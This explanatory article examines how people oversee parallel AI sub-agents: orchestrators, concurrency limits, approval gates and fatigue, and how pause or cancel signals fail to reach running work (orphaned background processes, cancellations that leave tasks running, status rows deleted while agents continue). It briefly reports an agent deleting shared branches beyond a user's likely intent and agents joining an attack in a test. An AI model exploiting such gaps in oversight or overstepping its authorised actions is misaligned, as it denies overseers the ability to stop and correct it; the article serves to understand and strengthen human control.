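# Human oversight of parallel AI agents: interrupting, pausing, prioritising and redirecting sub-agents

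## What are parallel sub-agents, and what does overseeing them involve?

Parallel sub-agents are AI programs that another AI program starts so that they can work on different parts of one task at the same time. By late 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI had made them a standard feature of their coding tools. People use them to search large bodies of code, run tests, compare documents and make changes that would take a single program much longer. Several sub-agents can also go wrong at the same time. Human oversight means that a responsible person can see what they are doing and can stop or redirect them early enough to make a difference.

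### How an agent works

An agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out with a tool and reads the result. The model itself only produces text. When that text includes a tool call (a request in a set format, such as a command to run some tests), the surrounding program runs the command and adds the output to what the model reads next. If the output lists two failed tests, the model might then request the file that the first test covers. The loop continues until the model writes a final answer instead of another request.

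*Self-Manager* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) represents such a run as a sequence of actions and observations (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …) that ends in an answer. The model picks each action based on the task and everything earlier in the sequence. A new instruction from a person therefore can't affect the model's choices until it appears in the sequence, so the earliest action it can change is the next one.

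A stop works differently, because the model can only request actions and the program around it can block them. Engineers call this program the harness. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes a harness that dispatches tool calls, manages what the model reads and enforces safety rules. The tool may run elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API*, the company's harness sends tool calls to a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and receives the results.

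Some tool calls only read data, while others have side effects, meaning they change something outside the agent. Some of these changes can't be reversed.

### Orchestrators and their sub-agents

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, starts other agents, called sub-agents, and collects their results. It starts each sub-agent with a tool call. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the orchestrator's model writes a description of the subtask. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, an ordinary sub-agent begins with that description and the project's standing instructions, but without the earlier conversation or the files the orchestrator has already read. It then runs its own loop. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the sub-agent's tool calls stay in its own record, and only its final message goes back to the orchestrator. The orchestrator combines these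 messages into one answer.

Meanwhile, the orchestrator can do some of the supervision before any person looks. OpenAI's developer guide, *Multi-agent*, lists six actions: start an agent, send it a message, give it more work, wait for updates, interrupt it, and list all agents with their status. In Xu and colleagues' system, the main agent receives an updated table of each sub-agent's task, state and running time in every round. In one run, it judged a sub-agent's job unnecessary and terminated it.

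People use parallel sub-agents partly for speed and partly to keep long logs and search results out of the main conversation. Xu and colleagues compared their parallel design with an ordinary single loop on 100 research tasks, using the same underlying model for both and another AI model to grade the reports. The parallel design scored modestly higher, at 44.3 compared with 40.5. OpenAI advises people to start with tasks that mostly involve reading, because agents that edit code at the same time can interfere with each other's work.

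Real projects mix reading with writing. Imagine a software company that is about to release a new version of its product, in which the subscription plans get new names. A release manager hands the job to an orchestrator, which starts four sub-agents:

- Release manager (a person)
  - Orchestrator
    - A edits the code, in a separate copy. The company can undo this, because its version control system keeps every earlier state.
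    - B runs tests on a test machine. There is nothing to undo except the cost.
    - C changes the customer database, rewriting the plan name in 50,000 records, 1,000 at a time. The company can undo this in part, from a backup, but would lose whatever customers have changed since the backup.
    - D writes and sends emails that tell customers their new plan. The company can delete a draft but cannot take back an email that has gone out.

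The four agents are siblings, meaning they run at the same time under the same parent. One sibling's work can affect another's. If C writes the wrong plan name into a record and D copies it into an email to a customer, correcting the record no longer repairs the mistake, because the company cannot recall the email.

### Independent sessions and orchestrated trees

The release manager could also run four separate sessions without an orchestrator. A session is one agent run that a person starts and can talk to directly, together with any sub-agents that run starts. The manager would give each session its job, read each result and work out what C's progress means for D. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* calls this arrangement "agent view", in which one screen shows every session, its state and whether it needs input, and the sessions report only to the person.

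In an orchestrated tree, the manager writes one request and the sub-agents report to the orchestrator. The manager may never address a particular sub-agent, or even know that it exists. This saves the manager a great deal of coordination, but the manager mostly sees summaries of summaries and may have to send corrections through the orchestrator.

How much control a person has over individual sub-agents depends on the product, and even on the interface. In Claude Code's terminal version, a user can open a running sub-agent's transcript, type a message to it, or stop it with one key. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can open a sub-agent's thread and ask Codex to steer or stop it. ChatGPT Work runs sub-agents on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI says the web sidebar shows their activity but has no controls for stopping or adjusting individual sub-agents.

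Some designs fall between the two arrangements. In Anthropic's experimental "agent teams", a lead agent assigns the work, but the person can talk to any member directly. A script can also take the orchestrator's place. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes scripts that run dozens or hundreds of agents and accept no instructions from the person during a run. The person can still answer permission requests, pause the whole run, and stop or restart a single agent.

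### How many can run at once

Makers set default limits on how many sub-agents can run at once, and users can change most of these limits. The figures for Claude Code are from October and November 2026, and those for OpenAI's developer interface are from July.

| Maker | Feature | Running at once, by default | Layers of nesting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code sub-agents | 20 per session | 3 | No limit |
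| Anthropic | Claude Code scripted workflows | 16, adjustable from 1 to 256 | Not stated | 1,000 per run |
| OpenAI | Multi-agent developer interface | 3 across the whole tree | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

These limits are not firm. In Claude Code, a finished sub-agent that resumes work counts towards the limit of 20 but isn't blocked by it, and a setting called ultracode turns the limit off. For Codex, OpenAI's *Subagents* gave a default of six simultaneous threads in June 2026. By September, OpenAI no longer published a number, and Codex chooses one itself if the user doesn't set it. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, allows eight simultaneous runs per session and five layers of nesting by default, according to its *Nested sub-agents and authentication*.

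Makers cite computing power, cost and runaway loops as reasons for such limits. Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, has no fixed cap. In *What is maximum sub agent creation limit?*, a post on Cursor's forum, He_Ro reported being unable to start more than 40 sub-agents and asked how to stop them all from one place. The reply attributed the failure to an overloaded program on the user's machine. This evidence does not establish how many agents a person can follow.

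### What a person can do to a running agent

Suppose C has converted 12,000 records when the release manager notices that it is also renaming the plans of customers who closed their accounts years ago. An interrupt is any signal that breaks into the running work, and the manager can choose from three.

Pausing C suspends its work so that it can continue later from a saved state, or checkpoint. C stops, ideally between two batches, and can resume at record 12,001 when the manager allows it. The 12,000 records it has already converted stay as they are. Cancelling C ends its work permanently. Cancelling doesn't restore the converted records either, and whoever finishes the job must first find out how far C got. Redirecting C changes its instructions while it works, for instance by telling it to skip closed accounts. Any closed accounts that C has already converted keep the wrong name unless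 the new instruction covers them too.

Prioritising means deciding which agent gets the manager's attention first. The manager might look at C now, for example, and leave a question from A for later. This has no direct effect on C, but with four agents to oversee, a poor choice can do as much harm as a late stop.

Products use these words loosely. OpenAI's "interrupt" action stops an agent's current turn but keeps its context, which is closer to a pause than to a cancellation. In Anthropic's scripted workflows, the pause key pauses the whole run, so a manager who wants to halt only C has to stop or restart it.

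### Approving beforehand, or watching and stepping in

A person can control an agent's action before it starts or while it is happening. An approval gate makes the software wait for a person to allow or reject an action. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) uses the term "human-in-the-loop checkpoint" for a review point where execution pauses to obtain permission, clarification or other input. If the person is away or distracted, an action at a gate does not happen, whereas an action the person is only watching goes ahead unless they notice a problem and react in time.

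The practice of watching and stepping in goes back to Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1967, he and William Ferrell described "supervisory control" as a way to operate remote mechanical arms when signal delays ruled out direct steering. The person sets goals for a computer near the machine, lets it handle the detailed movements, and intervenes when something goes wrong.

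Gates are probably safer for a single dangerous action, but they can produce too many requests to handle one at a time. C alone needs 50 batches. If each one waits for a click while A, B and D also send requests, the manager will look for a way to approve in bulk, and software offers several. Bui built manual, semi-automatic and automatic approval levels into OpenDev, an open-source coding agent, and Anthropic suggests that users allow the necessary tools in advance to avoid prompts on a long run.

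Bulk approval can cover more than the person intends. In Claude Code, a request from a background sub-agent appears in the main session with the sub-agent's name. If the manager grants C's request for the rest of the session, the permission applies to the whole session, including the orchestrator. Refusing the request blocks only that tool call, and C keeps running.

For the release, the manager could sensibly put approval gates before D's first mailing and before C accesses the live database, and let A and B run under observation. The manager still has to watch C after approving it, because the problem with the closed accounts shows up only in the records C changes.

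### Four conditions for keeping control

With any mix of gates and monitoring, the release manager keeps control only if they can see what is running, stop it before an irreversible side effect, change its direction, and confirm that their commands took effect.

To see what a sub-agent is doing, the manager needs at least its instructions and recent tool calls, because a row that reads "C: running" looks the same whether C is converting the right accounts or the wrong ones. Claude Code removes a sub-agent's row from its panel as soon as the sub-agent finishes successfully, and from the task list 30 seconds later, so a manager who was busy with A could easily miss that D had finished. The transcript still stays on disk for 30 days by default.

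Some sub-agents must be stopped sooner than others. The manager can halt A at almost any moment before the release and lose little. For C, the damage grows with every batch, and D must be stopped before it sends an email. Whether stopping the orchestrator also stops the agents below it depends on how the software passes the signal to them.

Claude Code's sub-agents accept corrections from both the person and the agent that launched them, but Anthropic does not let a message from another agent count as the person's approval. For example, the orchestrator can tell C to skip closed accounts, but it cannot answer a pending permission request on the manager's behalf.

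Confirmation is the condition people most easily forget, because when a button responds, they tend to assume the command worked, even though the agents may still be running. When a user stops one of Anthropic's scripted workflows, the run stays on the task panel for as long as any of its agents' processes are still running, and a second stop sends them the signal again. For C, the manager can check without relying on the agent software by looking at the database to see whether the number of converted records is still rising.

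## Why is it hard to step in before something goes wrong?

Anyone who steps in is reacting to something that has already happened. Suppose that C, the sub-agent converting the customer database, moves on to the closed accounts. The tool call has to appear on the release manager's screen. The manager has to notice it, understand that these are the wrong accounts, decide what to do and send a command, and the command has to reach C and take effect. C goes on converting records the whole time. The delay therefore has six parts:

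delay = appearing + noticing + understanding + deciding + sending + taking effect

Unless an approval gate holds the action back, the six parts together have to fit into the time before the damage happens. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person in the loop has no meaningful control if they arrive after the consequential change or have the wrong evidence. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that people need to act earlier, while an agent's divergences are still small.

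Adding agents slows intervention mostly because one person has to follow several records of work, so they take longer to notice and understand a problem. Commands can also take longer to reach the agents if they have to pass through an orchestrator. The time it takes to press a stop key hardly changes.

### How much happens during one reaction

*Illustration 1.* Eight agents each carry out one action every 20 seconds. A person needs 45 seconds from the moment an action appears until a stop takes effect. In that time the agents complete 18 actions, an average of 2.25 each.

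The numbers in the example are invented, but the pace is realistic. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. An average request took 4.3 minutes and 10.8 tool calls, or about one call every 24 seconds. Half of the requests finished within 39 seconds, so a person who took 45 seconds to react would have been too late to interrupt them.

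If only one of the eight agents is making a mistake, the slow reaction allows two or three bad actions, and the other agents' work is probably fine. All 18 actions may be affected when the agents share a mistake, for example because the orchestrator gave them the same wrong instruction, or when they build on each other's results. *From Conversation to Orchestration* (Schömbs, Zhang et al., 2025) gives an invented example of agents that sell goods on an online marketplace. One agent misreads a competitor's discount and cuts the seller's prices. A second then offers buyers even steeper discounts, while a third advertises the items at the wrong price. Stopping the first agent at that point doesn't withdraw the offers or the advertisements.

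The damage an agent can do before someone stops it also depends on how much it can do in one action. If C converts one batch per tool call, it gets through two or three batches, or up to 3,000 records, in the 45 seconds it takes someone to react, and the company has a backup. D could send the whole mailing in a single tool call, before anyone could react, so the manager wants a gate before D's first mailing.

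### Getting round to each agent

The first illustration assumes that the person is already looking at the right screen. With several agents, they usually aren't.

*Illustration 2.* A person checks eight sessions in turn and spends 40 seconds on each, so a full round takes 320 seconds. If something goes wrong in a session just after the person has looked at it, more than five minutes may pass before they see it. If the problem starts at a random moment, the average wait is about half that.

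An agent that takes one action every 20 seconds can complete 16 actions during one round. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of agents, including 20, Claude Code's default sub-agent limit.

| Agents | Time for one round | Actions by each agent | Actions by all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 seconds | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 160 seconds | 8 | 32 |
| 8 | 320 seconds | 16 | 128 |
| 20 | 800 seconds | 40 | 800 |

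Doubling the number of agents doubles the time a round takes but quadruples the number of actions during it, because there are twice as many agents and each has twice as long. With four sub-agents, the release manager could come back to C after 160 seconds and find another 8,000 converted records. Some groups are far larger. The evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack during a test in July. A person spending ten seconds on each of them would have needed almost two hours.

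Few people check their agents in a fixed order, and alerts can bring them to the right one sooner. But software can only raise an alert for something it can detect, such as a crash, a finished task or a permission request. C's work on the closed accounts triggers no alert because every batch succeeds. People can miss even the events that software can detect. In *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), developers said they had missed agents that were stuck or waiting for an answer.

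*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) compared visible failures with silent ones, in which nothing on the screen prompts the person to check. The 36 people in the study ran tests and inspected the agents' output, but they didn't produce the evidence needed to expose the silent defects. So a person can be looking at the right agent, and working quite hard, and still not notice a defect.

When an orchestrator delegates work to sub-agents, a sub-agent's actions may not appear in the main conversation, because its tool calls stay in its own record. Zhu and colleagues found that a call that starts a sub-agent can take minutes to finish. A manager who reads only the main conversation learns about a sub-agent's mistake when the sub-agent reports back, if it mentions the mistake at all.

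### Agents write faster than people read

Once the manager has opened C's record, they still have to read it. Long and colleagues compare the output speed of coding agents, 33.9 to 46.8 tokens a second, with an adult reading speed of about 5.3. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. The output speeds come from Zhu and colleagues, who measured medians of 46.8 tokens a second for Claude Code and 33.9 for Codex. For the reading speed, Long and colleagues converted an estimate of 238 words a minute for adults silently reading English non-fiction:

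238 words a minute ÷ 60 ÷ 0.75 words per token ≈ 5.3 tokens a second

On these figures, one agent writes six to nine times as fast as a person reads, but the real gap is smaller. Zhu and colleagues timed the models only while they were generating text, and agents spend about 60% of their working time waiting for tools. The researchers' token counts also include the models' internal reasoning, which users can't read in the logs because Anthropic and OpenAI encrypt it.

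The same data allow a fairer estimate. The agents produced 186.9 million tokens in 2,783 hours of work on requests, or just under 19 tokens a second. About two-fifths of Codex's output was reasoning. If that share holds for both products, around 11 readable tokens a second remain. One agent would still produce text twice as fast as a person can read it, and four agents about eight times as fast. This estimate excludes the files and command results the agents read, which a reviewer may need to judge whether an action made sense.

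Agents produce more text than a person can sensibly read in full. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which one user task produced roughly 12 actions and 3,200 words, which would take more than 13 minutes to read at average speed. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, several interviewees said they skipped the agent's reasoning or gave up on reading it because it took too much time or attention. They are probably right to skim, but they may miss the line that shows they need to step in.

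Even a few agents can be too many for people to oversee. Long and colleagues also cite *Managing Multi-Agent Research Systems*, a 2026 paper by Brian Kitano and colleagues about a six-week deployment of three research agents running at once. The volume of information overwhelmed the users, and Kitano and colleagues responded by sorting the agents' records into categories. A single deployment can't establish three as a general limit, but it suggests that users can be overwhelmed by far fewer than the 20 agents that Claude Code allows.

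### Reading the record without finding the error

Shorter records would help if people reliably found the errors in them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies with 12 participants each. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research interface where users can follow an agent's steps in text and screenshots as it browses the web.

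In the first study, participants had the agent work on three tasks at the same time: putting a particular pizza in an online shopping cart, listing all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 gave a wrong result. The aquarium task had the most errors, with ten wrong answers out of twelve. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the correct answer.

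Whether participants noticed a problem also depended partly on timing. Washington State residents pay a different price, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Two participants noticed this assumption, one after a prompt from Magentic-UI and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant said that it was hard to go back after missing the moment something happened.

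The study had no comparison group that ran one task at a time, so it can't show how many of these errors people missed because they were multitasking. They would surely have missed some anyway. In the second study, participants had no other agents to watch and only had to judge whether a finished answer was correct. When the answer was wrong, they recognised this in 39% of cases with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and in 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The two designs used different tasks, so these figures are only roughly comparable. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

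Participants took between five and nine minutes on average to judge a wrong answer, depending on the design. That includes time for thinking aloud and filling in a form, so it isn't a reaction time. Still, the 45 seconds in the first illustration looks optimistic for errors that take investigation. A manager can recognise a misdirected email at a glance, but may have to look up what an account's status code means to see that C is converting closed accounts.

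For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. A better display can therefore help people understand a record faster but still leave them with the wrong conclusion, and the time saved is not worth it if they now feel less need to check.

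### When the command arrives

After the manager decides to redirect C, the message still has to reach C's model. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues studied, a message that a user sends while the agent is working reaches the model with the next tool result, so the wait depends on the tool call in progress. The median call takes 0.3 seconds, and nine out of ten finish within 14 seconds.

Those figures understate how long a correction may have to wait. Calls of more than a minute made up only 4% of calls but 85% of all tool time, and tools accounted for about 60% of the time that agents spent on requests. Multiplying the two shares suggests that a working agent is inside one of these long calls roughly half the time, though a few very long requests weigh heavily in this estimate. A correction sent at a random moment could easily have to wait a minute or more. If C has started a script that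 converts ten batches in one tool call, it won't read "skip the closed accounts" until all ten are done.

An orchestrator adds another stage. Schömbs and colleagues point out that users may want to change their instructions after the orchestrator has handed out the work and the sub-agents have started on it. The change may not take effect immediately, because the sub-agents keep working in parallel while the update spreads. They may also receive it at different times. D could already be leaving closed accounts out of the mailing while C is still renaming their plans, and for a while the two would be following different instructions.

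Schömbs and colleagues describe two existing ways to halt the work. Users of Magentic-UI can click into the live browser view to pause the agent and take over. In LangGraph Studio, a tool for building agent systems, developers can set interrupts before or after a particular step. Schömbs and colleagues doubt that either will scale to several browsing agents running while others write code. They leave open the question of how users could prioritise or interrupt parallel tasks without losing control of the whole system. They rely on reasoning and invented examples rather than an experiment, although tool timings from Zhu and colleagues give some support to their worry about delay.

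### Approval fatigue

Because watching is so slow, a system can require a person's approval before every action that could do harm. But people who are asked to approve again and again stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

Even a perfectly attentive reviewer might accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, because by default it asks before running commands or modifying files, and most of those actions are presumably harmless. The acceptance rate therefore doesn't prove that people have stopped looking. More direct evidence comes from *Let the Agent Do It?*, in which 25.2% of the surveyed practitioners said that their attention to permission requests was limited or had declined. One interviewee paid less attention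 as the requests became familiar, while another had become more careful after reading "horror stories" about agents. These are self-reports, so they miss people who haven't noticed their attention slipping.

The approval requests that deserve a refusal also tend to look ordinary. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A tired reviewer would see a request to delete branches, remember asking for something like that, and approve it.

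Approval gates also take more of the manager's time when there are more agents. If the manager spends 15 seconds on each of C's 50 batches, C alone takes up 12.5 minutes. At two seconds each, the approvals take less than two minutes, but the manager may miss the batch with the closed accounts, which looks much like the ones before it. Each agent is idle while it waits for an answer. Zhu and colleagues found that when agents waited for their user's next message, the median wait was 1.4 minutes, and one wait in ten lasted more than 20 minutes. A manager with four idle agents has a strong reason to answer quickly, and the practitioners' study found that time pressure reduces attention further.

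Anthropic responded by handing many of these approvals to a second AI model. The person then has fewer prompts to click through, and their attention to the rest matters more.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think user fatigue is only part of the problem, because the design of agents weakens the abilities that oversight depends on. They argue that checking finished work isn't enough, since agents can do harmful or irreversible things along the way, so someone has to judge an agent's actions while it works. Current products leave this to the user, who is also trying to do their own job and has to follow plans, reasoning and tool calls that arrive faster than anyone can review them.

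People who oversee several agents at once rely on quick judgements. For example, they may assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. They also get less practice at doing the work themselves. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called this kind of problem an irony of automation, because the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

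Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they don't demonstrate it in a deployed agent. Companies use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident, simplified summaries, which would make careful checking even harder.

The paper is a position paper, and the evidence for its steps is uneven. Approval fatigue and quick judgements are well documented among people who use agents. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes largely from studies of other settings, such as one of people who wrote essays with a chatbot, and may not apply to supervising software agents. Research on developers may also miss the hardest cases. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) had tasks small enough that they could choose whether to watch the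 agent in real time, so their habits are weak evidence of how someone would supervise eight long runs.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is already under way. Another is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, and propose letting users review related actions as a batch. But they argue that explanations don't help much if people lack the attention to examine them. They say organisations also need breaks, rotations and reviewers who don't benefit from a quick approval. The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues supports their point about explanations, since its improved display made people faster and more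 confident but not more accurate.

Usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026 suggest, at least at first sight, that using agents doesn't simply make people passive. New users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

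Part of the increase may come from the change in approvals. Users who approve each action can reject it before it runs, so they have less need to interrupt than users who have turned approvals off and can object only by interrupting. The experienced users may also have given the agent harder tasks, and people who were bad at supervising it may have stopped using it. The figures don't show whether the interruptions came in time or were right. The finding is evidence against the idea that experienced users just stop supervising, but the published rates don't separate people running one agent from people running eight, so they don't show how often people interrupt agents working in parallel.

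A better test would be the one Mitchell and colleagues suggest, which is to plant known errors in an agent's output and record whether the overseer finds them. Running it with the same people overseeing one, four and eight agents would show how much of the problem comes from fatigue and how much from the number of agents.

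## What happens when one agent, a branch or the whole group is paused?

When the release manager presses a stop key, the signal has to reach whatever is doing the work. For C, that may be a script C started on another machine, two levels below the orchestrator. Whether and how soon the work stops depends on how far down the tree the software passes the signal and how often the running code checks for it. Pausing C also affects D, which copies plan names from the records C is changing.

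### Where an interrupt can take effect

The harness can interrupt a model while it is writing text and lose only some of that text, because a harness normally runs a tool call only after the model has finished writing the request.

The gap between two tool calls is almost as good a place to stop. The harness has the last result and hasn't yet sent the next request, so nothing is half done. Approval gates use this gap. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes how they work in Deep Agents, a toolkit for building agents. The developer lists the tools that need approval. When the model requests one of them, the software saves the run's state and returns control to the surrounding program. The tool runs only if a person approves the request, perhaps after editing it.

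Some software checks for interrupts only between steps. Several tool calls can run at once within a step, so a pause takes effect only after the slowest one finishes. If agent C starts a one-minute conversion and a ten-minute backup together, a pause requested two minutes later takes effect after another eight minutes.

The harness can also end the operating-system process that is running the tool. This works at any moment, including halfway through a batch.

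*Illustration 3.* C starts a script that converts ten batches of 1,000 records in a single tool call, beginning at record 12,001. Each batch takes 20 seconds. The manager's stop arrives halfway through the fourth batch, at record 15,500.

| Where the stop takes effect | Further wait | Records converted in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the script, which checks for a signal after each batch | 10 seconds | 16,000 |
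| Between C's tool calls | 130 seconds | 22,000 |
| Immediately, by ending the script's process | None | 15,500 or 15,000 |

The last figure depends on whether the script wraps each batch in a transaction, a group of changes that the database applies completely or not at all. If it does, the database discards the unfinished batch and 15,000 converted records remain. If it doesn't, the 500 records stay converted, but C's log may still end at 15,000.

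### Asking a program to stop, or forcing it

A script that checks for a signal after each batch uses cooperative cancellation. The software sets a flag, often called a cancellation token, and the running code has to check it. When well-written code finds the flag set, it finishes its current step, releases any locks and records its progress. Code that never checks the flag keeps running.

Many agent tools depend on this kind of cooperation. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools, and its maintainers publish software kits for writing those tools. In the Ruby kit, according to the MCP documentation, a cancellation never ends a tool's code by force, so long-running tools have to keep checking a token for cancellation. The C# kit also passes a token to the tool. The stop key therefore works on a ten-minute job only if the tool's programmer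 added the check.

Forced termination works even if the program has no code to handle it. On Linux and macOS, a program can catch an ordinary request to terminate and clean up first, but it can't catch or ignore the kill signal. Force may be the only way to end a script stuck waiting for a reply that never comes. A script killed this way can't clean up, so it may leave a half-written file or a lock that blocks the next run. Force also works only on machines that the harness controls. If D has already handed 50,000 addresses to a mail service, ending D's process doesn't stop the service from sending.

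Programs often combine the two methods by asking first, waiting a few seconds and then using force. The right wait depends on the work. B needs hardly any, since losing half a test run does little harm, but C should get at least the 20 seconds that one batch takes.

### Why typing "stop" is different

A manager may type "stop" into the message box. The harness treats this as an ordinary message to the model, so it waits in a queue until the current tool calls finish. The model then has to understand the message and act on it, and it could fail at either.

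In Claude Code, a user can press Ctrl+Enter to send queued messages immediately, but according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, this doesn't necessarily stop anything. Claude Code moves any running shell commands and sub-agents that can run in the background there, and they continue while the model reads the message. The orchestrator could therefore acknowledge "stop" while C keeps converting records. Before version 2.1.281, the same shortcut interrupted the turn, so long-time users may still expect it to.

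Pressing Esc interrupts the turn, and Claude Code then sends whatever was in the queue. A message stays grey until the model starts responding to it, so the user can see whether a "stop" message is still waiting.

### From the manager to the database

In the release example, a stop has to pass through five links to reach everything C has started, and it can get lost at any of them.

1. *From the manager to the harness.* The key has to mean "stop" on the current screen. In Claude Code's agent view, Esc takes the user back to the command line or to an earlier conversation, and Anthropic's *Agent view* explains that the sessions keep running. Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, has a similar trap. According to Cognition's *Keyboard shortcuts*, Esc interrupts a working agent, but in the panel that lists sub-agents it only closes the panel. The key that cancels the selected sub-agent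 is x.

2. *From the main session to the sub-agents.* Esc stops the orchestrator's current response or tool call. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Interactive mode* lists a separate command for ending all background sub-agents, Ctrl+X followed by Ctrl+K, which the user has to enter twice within three seconds. A manager who has only pressed Esc shouldn't assume that C has stopped.

3. *Through the orchestrator.* If the manager asks the orchestrator to stop C, the orchestrator has to be free to read the request. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, found that products differ here. Kimi Code, a Chinese coding agent, makes its orchestrator wait until a whole batch of sub-agents has finished, whereas the orchestrator in Codex keeps working and can exchange messages with its sub-agents. The research system that Xu and colleagues built also leaves the orchestrator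 free, and gives it separate commands for terminating a sub-agent and for deleting its row from the status table. In their published pseudocode, deleting a row doesn't stop the sub-agent, so a running sub-agent could vanish from the table and carry on.

4. *From C to its script.* C may have started the script in the background. Claude Code can also move it there, because a command that reaches its time limit normally goes to the background instead of ending. In a local session, it can then run indefinitely. Anthropic has closed some of the gaps. If a sub-agent runs in the foreground, its background commands end when its run ends, even after an interruption. On macOS and Linux, stopping a background task also stops processes that have detached themselves from it.

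5. *From the script to the outside world.* A database server may go on with a long command after the script that sent it has gone. A mail service will work through its queue.

An orphan is work that continues after its run has been cancelled. Claude Code's task list helps users find orphans because Anthropic designed it to show everything running in the background of the current session and to let the user stop each item. It can't show the mail service's queue, so the manager has to check that separately.

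The order of the stops matters too. If the manager cancels C but leaves the orchestrator running, the orchestrator may treat C as a failed worker and start a replacement with the same instructions. In one run that Li and colleagues examined, a Claude Code orchestrator similarly relaunched stalled design work with an unchanged brief until it had made four attempts and run out of time. If the manager stops the orchestrator first, the orchestrator can no longer pass a stop on to C. A safer design has the harness block new sub-agents and then cancel the existing ones, without relying on any model to relay the command. The harness reports the group as stopped only after checking that every process has ended.

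### What a cancellation message guarantees

C might use a tool on another company's server, or the orchestrator might delegate part of the release to another company's agent. The harness can't end processes on that company's systems, so it has to send a message asking them to stop. Two open standards define such messages. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that MCP covers how an agent uses a tool, while Agent2Agent (A2A) covers how one agent delegates work to another.

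Under the Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a server that receives a cancellation should stop working on the request, free its resources and send no response. It may ignore the cancellation if the work has finished or can't be cancelled. If a response arrives anyway, the program that sent the request should ignore it. This rule keeps the results of cancelled requests out of the conversation, but it can also hide a side effect. Suppose D asks a mail server to send 1,000 emails and the manager cancels just after they are sent. The confirmation arrives after the cancellation, so D's harness discards it, and D's record shows the mailing as cancelled even though 1,000 customers have the email.

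For a longer job, a server can answer a tool call with a task, which has an identifier that the harness uses to check progress. The server alone decides when to do this, and the harness then needs a separate command to cancel the job. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server must acknowledge this command but doesn't have to stop the work, so the task's status may remain "working" and later change to "completed". The harness may delete its information about the task as soon as it has sent the cancellation. That is convenient for ordinary software, but for a database migration the harness should keep the identifier and continue checking until the task has ended.

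A2A's guarantee is similarly limited. The server tries to cancel the task but may not succeed. If the task has already ended, the server returns an error, so the manager knows the cancellation came too late. The manager may have no way to check how far the work got because, as Ghumare notes, the caller sees a task identifier and a series of states, but not the agent's tools, memory or plan. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, the documentation of a toolkit that supports A2A, warns that a "canceled" status acknowledges the intention to cancel and doesn't prove that the worker has stopped.

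| Message | What the receiving side does | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| MCP, ordinary request | Should stop, but may ignore the message if it can't cancel | The action finishes and the harness ignores the result |
| MCP, task | Must acknowledge, but need not stop | The task ends as "completed" |
| A2A, task | Attempts to cancel, or returns an error | The work continues after a "canceled" status |

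A standard probably can't guarantee much more, because some actions can't stop halfway. The manager's screen could make this clear by showing "stop requested" after the acknowledgement and "stopped" only once the work has ended.

### Pausing C, C and D, or all four

Suppose that the manager's stop does reach C, and that C pauses cleanly after 16,000 records. The other three agents are still running.

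If only C pauses, D keeps writing emails from a database in which some records have new plan names and others have old ones. If D instead waits for C to report each finished batch, it soon runs out of work. D can't tell whether C is paused, slow or crashed unless the software reports it. Pausing C alone would be a good choice if no other agent needed its output before it finished, but D does.

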